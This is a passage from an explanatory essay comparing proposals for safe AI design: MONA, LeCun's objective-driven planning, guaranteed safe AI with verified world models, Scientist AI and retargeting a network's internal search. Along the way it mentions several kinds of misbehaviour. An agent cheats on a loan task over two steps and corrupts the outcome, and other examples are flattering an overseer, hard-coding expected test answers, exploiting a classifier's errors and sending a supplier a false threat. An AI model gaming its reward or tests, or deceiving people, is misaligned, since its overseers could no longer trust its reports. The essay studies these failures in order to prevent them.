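This result seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that shopping advisers became more honest when customers saw the outcome before rating the advice. But those advisers misled customers within one conversation, where showing the outcome exposes the lie, whereas the loan agent cheated over two steps and corrupted the outcome itself. MONA does not stop single-step cheating, such as flattering the overseer in one reply or hard-coding the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the reward and to handle single-step cheating by other means, such as better oversight.

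### An objective that engineers can read

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) takes the other approach. The design, which LeCun now calls objective-driven AI, keeps the world model and the scorer in separate modules. The system looks for the actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[ I(\hat{s}_t) + T(\hat{s}_t) \big].$$

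Designers fix the intrinsic cost $I$, which is loosely like a person's innate drives, such as the avoidance of pain. The trained critic $T$ estimates future intrinsic cost. Some terms of the cost can serve as guardrails. The system applies them each time it plans, so they don't depend on training to make good behaviour habitual. LeCun sees AI safety as an engineering problem, much like making aircraft safe.

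The design lets an engineer correct the warehouse cart that broke the vase without retraining its policy. An engineer who can read the cart's score can see that it omits the vase and subtract 5 points for breaking it. The short corridor then scores −2 instead of 3, so the cart takes the long one, which still scores 2.

However, this works only if the world model represents the vase. A learned model describes a scene as a long list of numbers, none of them labelled "vase broken". The engineer would have to train a classifier to recognise broken vases from those numbers, and the planner would then search for plans that the classifier accepts. That search can find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, just as the planner in the Wall task exploited its model's errors. If the encoder has dropped the vase, as LeWM's encoder dropped the disc, no classifier can recover it. So a modular design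 lets people read the scoring formula, but they may not understand the states it scores.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that LeCun's plan for controllable and kind AI leaves a hard technical problem unsolved. Nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would produce such an AI. Programmers can't define kindness in a few lines of code. They could train a network on examples of kind and unkind behaviour, but a capable planner will consider plans unlike any of the examples, where the network is least reliable. Timing is also a problem, since a system can't plan to respect a person's wishes before it has learned what they are. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to safe AI if somebody solves the intrinsic cost problem. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might solve it.

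Researchers have already built planners of this general kind, and the robot-arm experiments with V-JEPA 2 support LeCun's view that planning in a learned state space can work, at least over short distances. The experiments provide little evidence about the guardrails, because such planners mainly minimize the distance to a goal, and keeping a cup near a target is far easier to specify than not harming people.

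### Proofs about a model

The guaranteed safe AI programme goes further in making the parts explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. In simplified form, the verifier has to show that

$$P_M(\text{specification violated} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon,$$

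where $M$ is the world model, $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\varepsilon$ is the risk that people are willing to accept.

For a cart on a small grid, the model could list every position of the cart and of a worker, and the specification could forbid the two from sharing a square. A verifier could then check every case. Such a proof covers rare situations that tests might miss, and it holds however hard the system searches, as long as the search can only produce policies that the verifier accepts.

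However, the proof only shows what happens in the model. A verifier that relied on the faulty position data from the Wall task could prove that a robot stops a metre from a wall when the robot actually drives into it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the model, which helps if the true behaviour is among the possibilities considered. This is plausible for a cart, but for an AI that negotiates with suppliers, the model would have to cover how people react to what they read, and the specification would have to define deception.

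The 2024 paper presents a framework rather than a working system for general-purpose AI. Like Scientist AI's guardrail, the approach needs a definition of harm that still works when a planner searches for ways around it, which is difficult to produce. Bengio and colleagues admit that producing such a definition would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think their own $H$ can be imperfect because training never rewards the Predictor for getting around it. That argument does not apply to a planner that optimises against the specification directly.

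### Changing the target of a search inside a network

Both LeCun and Dalrymple want designers to build the parts separately from the start. John Wentworth instead starts with a network that has already learned to search. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding the search process inside the network, finding the network's own concept of something people want it to pursue, and making that concept the target of the search.

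This method assumes that the network contains a general search process whose target can be changed, and that its internal concepts match human ones closely enough to be useful. If so, researchers could set the network's goal directly and would no longer have to worry that training had given it an unintended goal. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's internal language than "human values". Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

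A commenter doubts that capable networks will work this way. A network cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans, so it might generate ten, or a million, and choose the best. Generating the plans would then be most of the work, and changing the target of the final choice would not change how they are generated. In the supplier example, a new scorer can reject the false threat, but it can select an honest and effective email only if the policy has drafted one.

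Another commenter argues that someone who retargeted Stockfish to own as many pawns as possible could keep its search, but its methods for judging who is winning and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point is a helpful guide whichever point one wants to reach. This is true of mazes, but the evidence from real networks slightly favours the sceptics. Where later layers of the chess network overrode its lookahead, changing the lookahead's target might not have changed the move.

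### What each design gives up

The Scientist AI Predictor cannot learn by trying actions and being rewarded for the results, which is how many current agents acquire their skills. It also does not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to pay for its full training. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle match a language model's predictions, because converting the text into observations adds information and removes none. They leave active work, such as running experiments and using tools, to the scaffold. If developers use an agent trained on outcomes for this work, they regain the lost skills but also the risk that the Predictor was meant to avoid.

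AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to experts, illustrates MONA's drawback most clearly. An overseer who judged moves before seeing their results would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA agents could still surpass people, since judging a step is easier than inventing it, but such agents would miss some excellent strategies as well as harmful ones. They intend the method for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for those of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring sufficient.

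An objective-driven planner gives up the least in principle, because it may use any plan its model can evaluate. In practice, it has to search before each action, and its skill is limited by the model's accuracy. Guaranteed safe AI gives up every policy that the verifier cannot prove safe, including many that would have been harmless. How much useful behavior this excludes depends on the task. Requiring a proof might exclude almost nothing useful for a cart on a grid, but nearly every email for an AI that writes to suppliers.

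A retargeted network could lose any shortcuts it had learned for its old goal. One commenter compares the likely gap in performance to the one between an outdated kind of machine learning and modern neural networks. Another expects that people with good enough tools would retarget all the important systems at once, so that none would have to compete with unmodified rivals. That requires much more coordination between developers than any of these designs does on paper. But all the designs face the same competitive pressure, since a company that accepts a weaker system for safety has to worry about one that doesn't.
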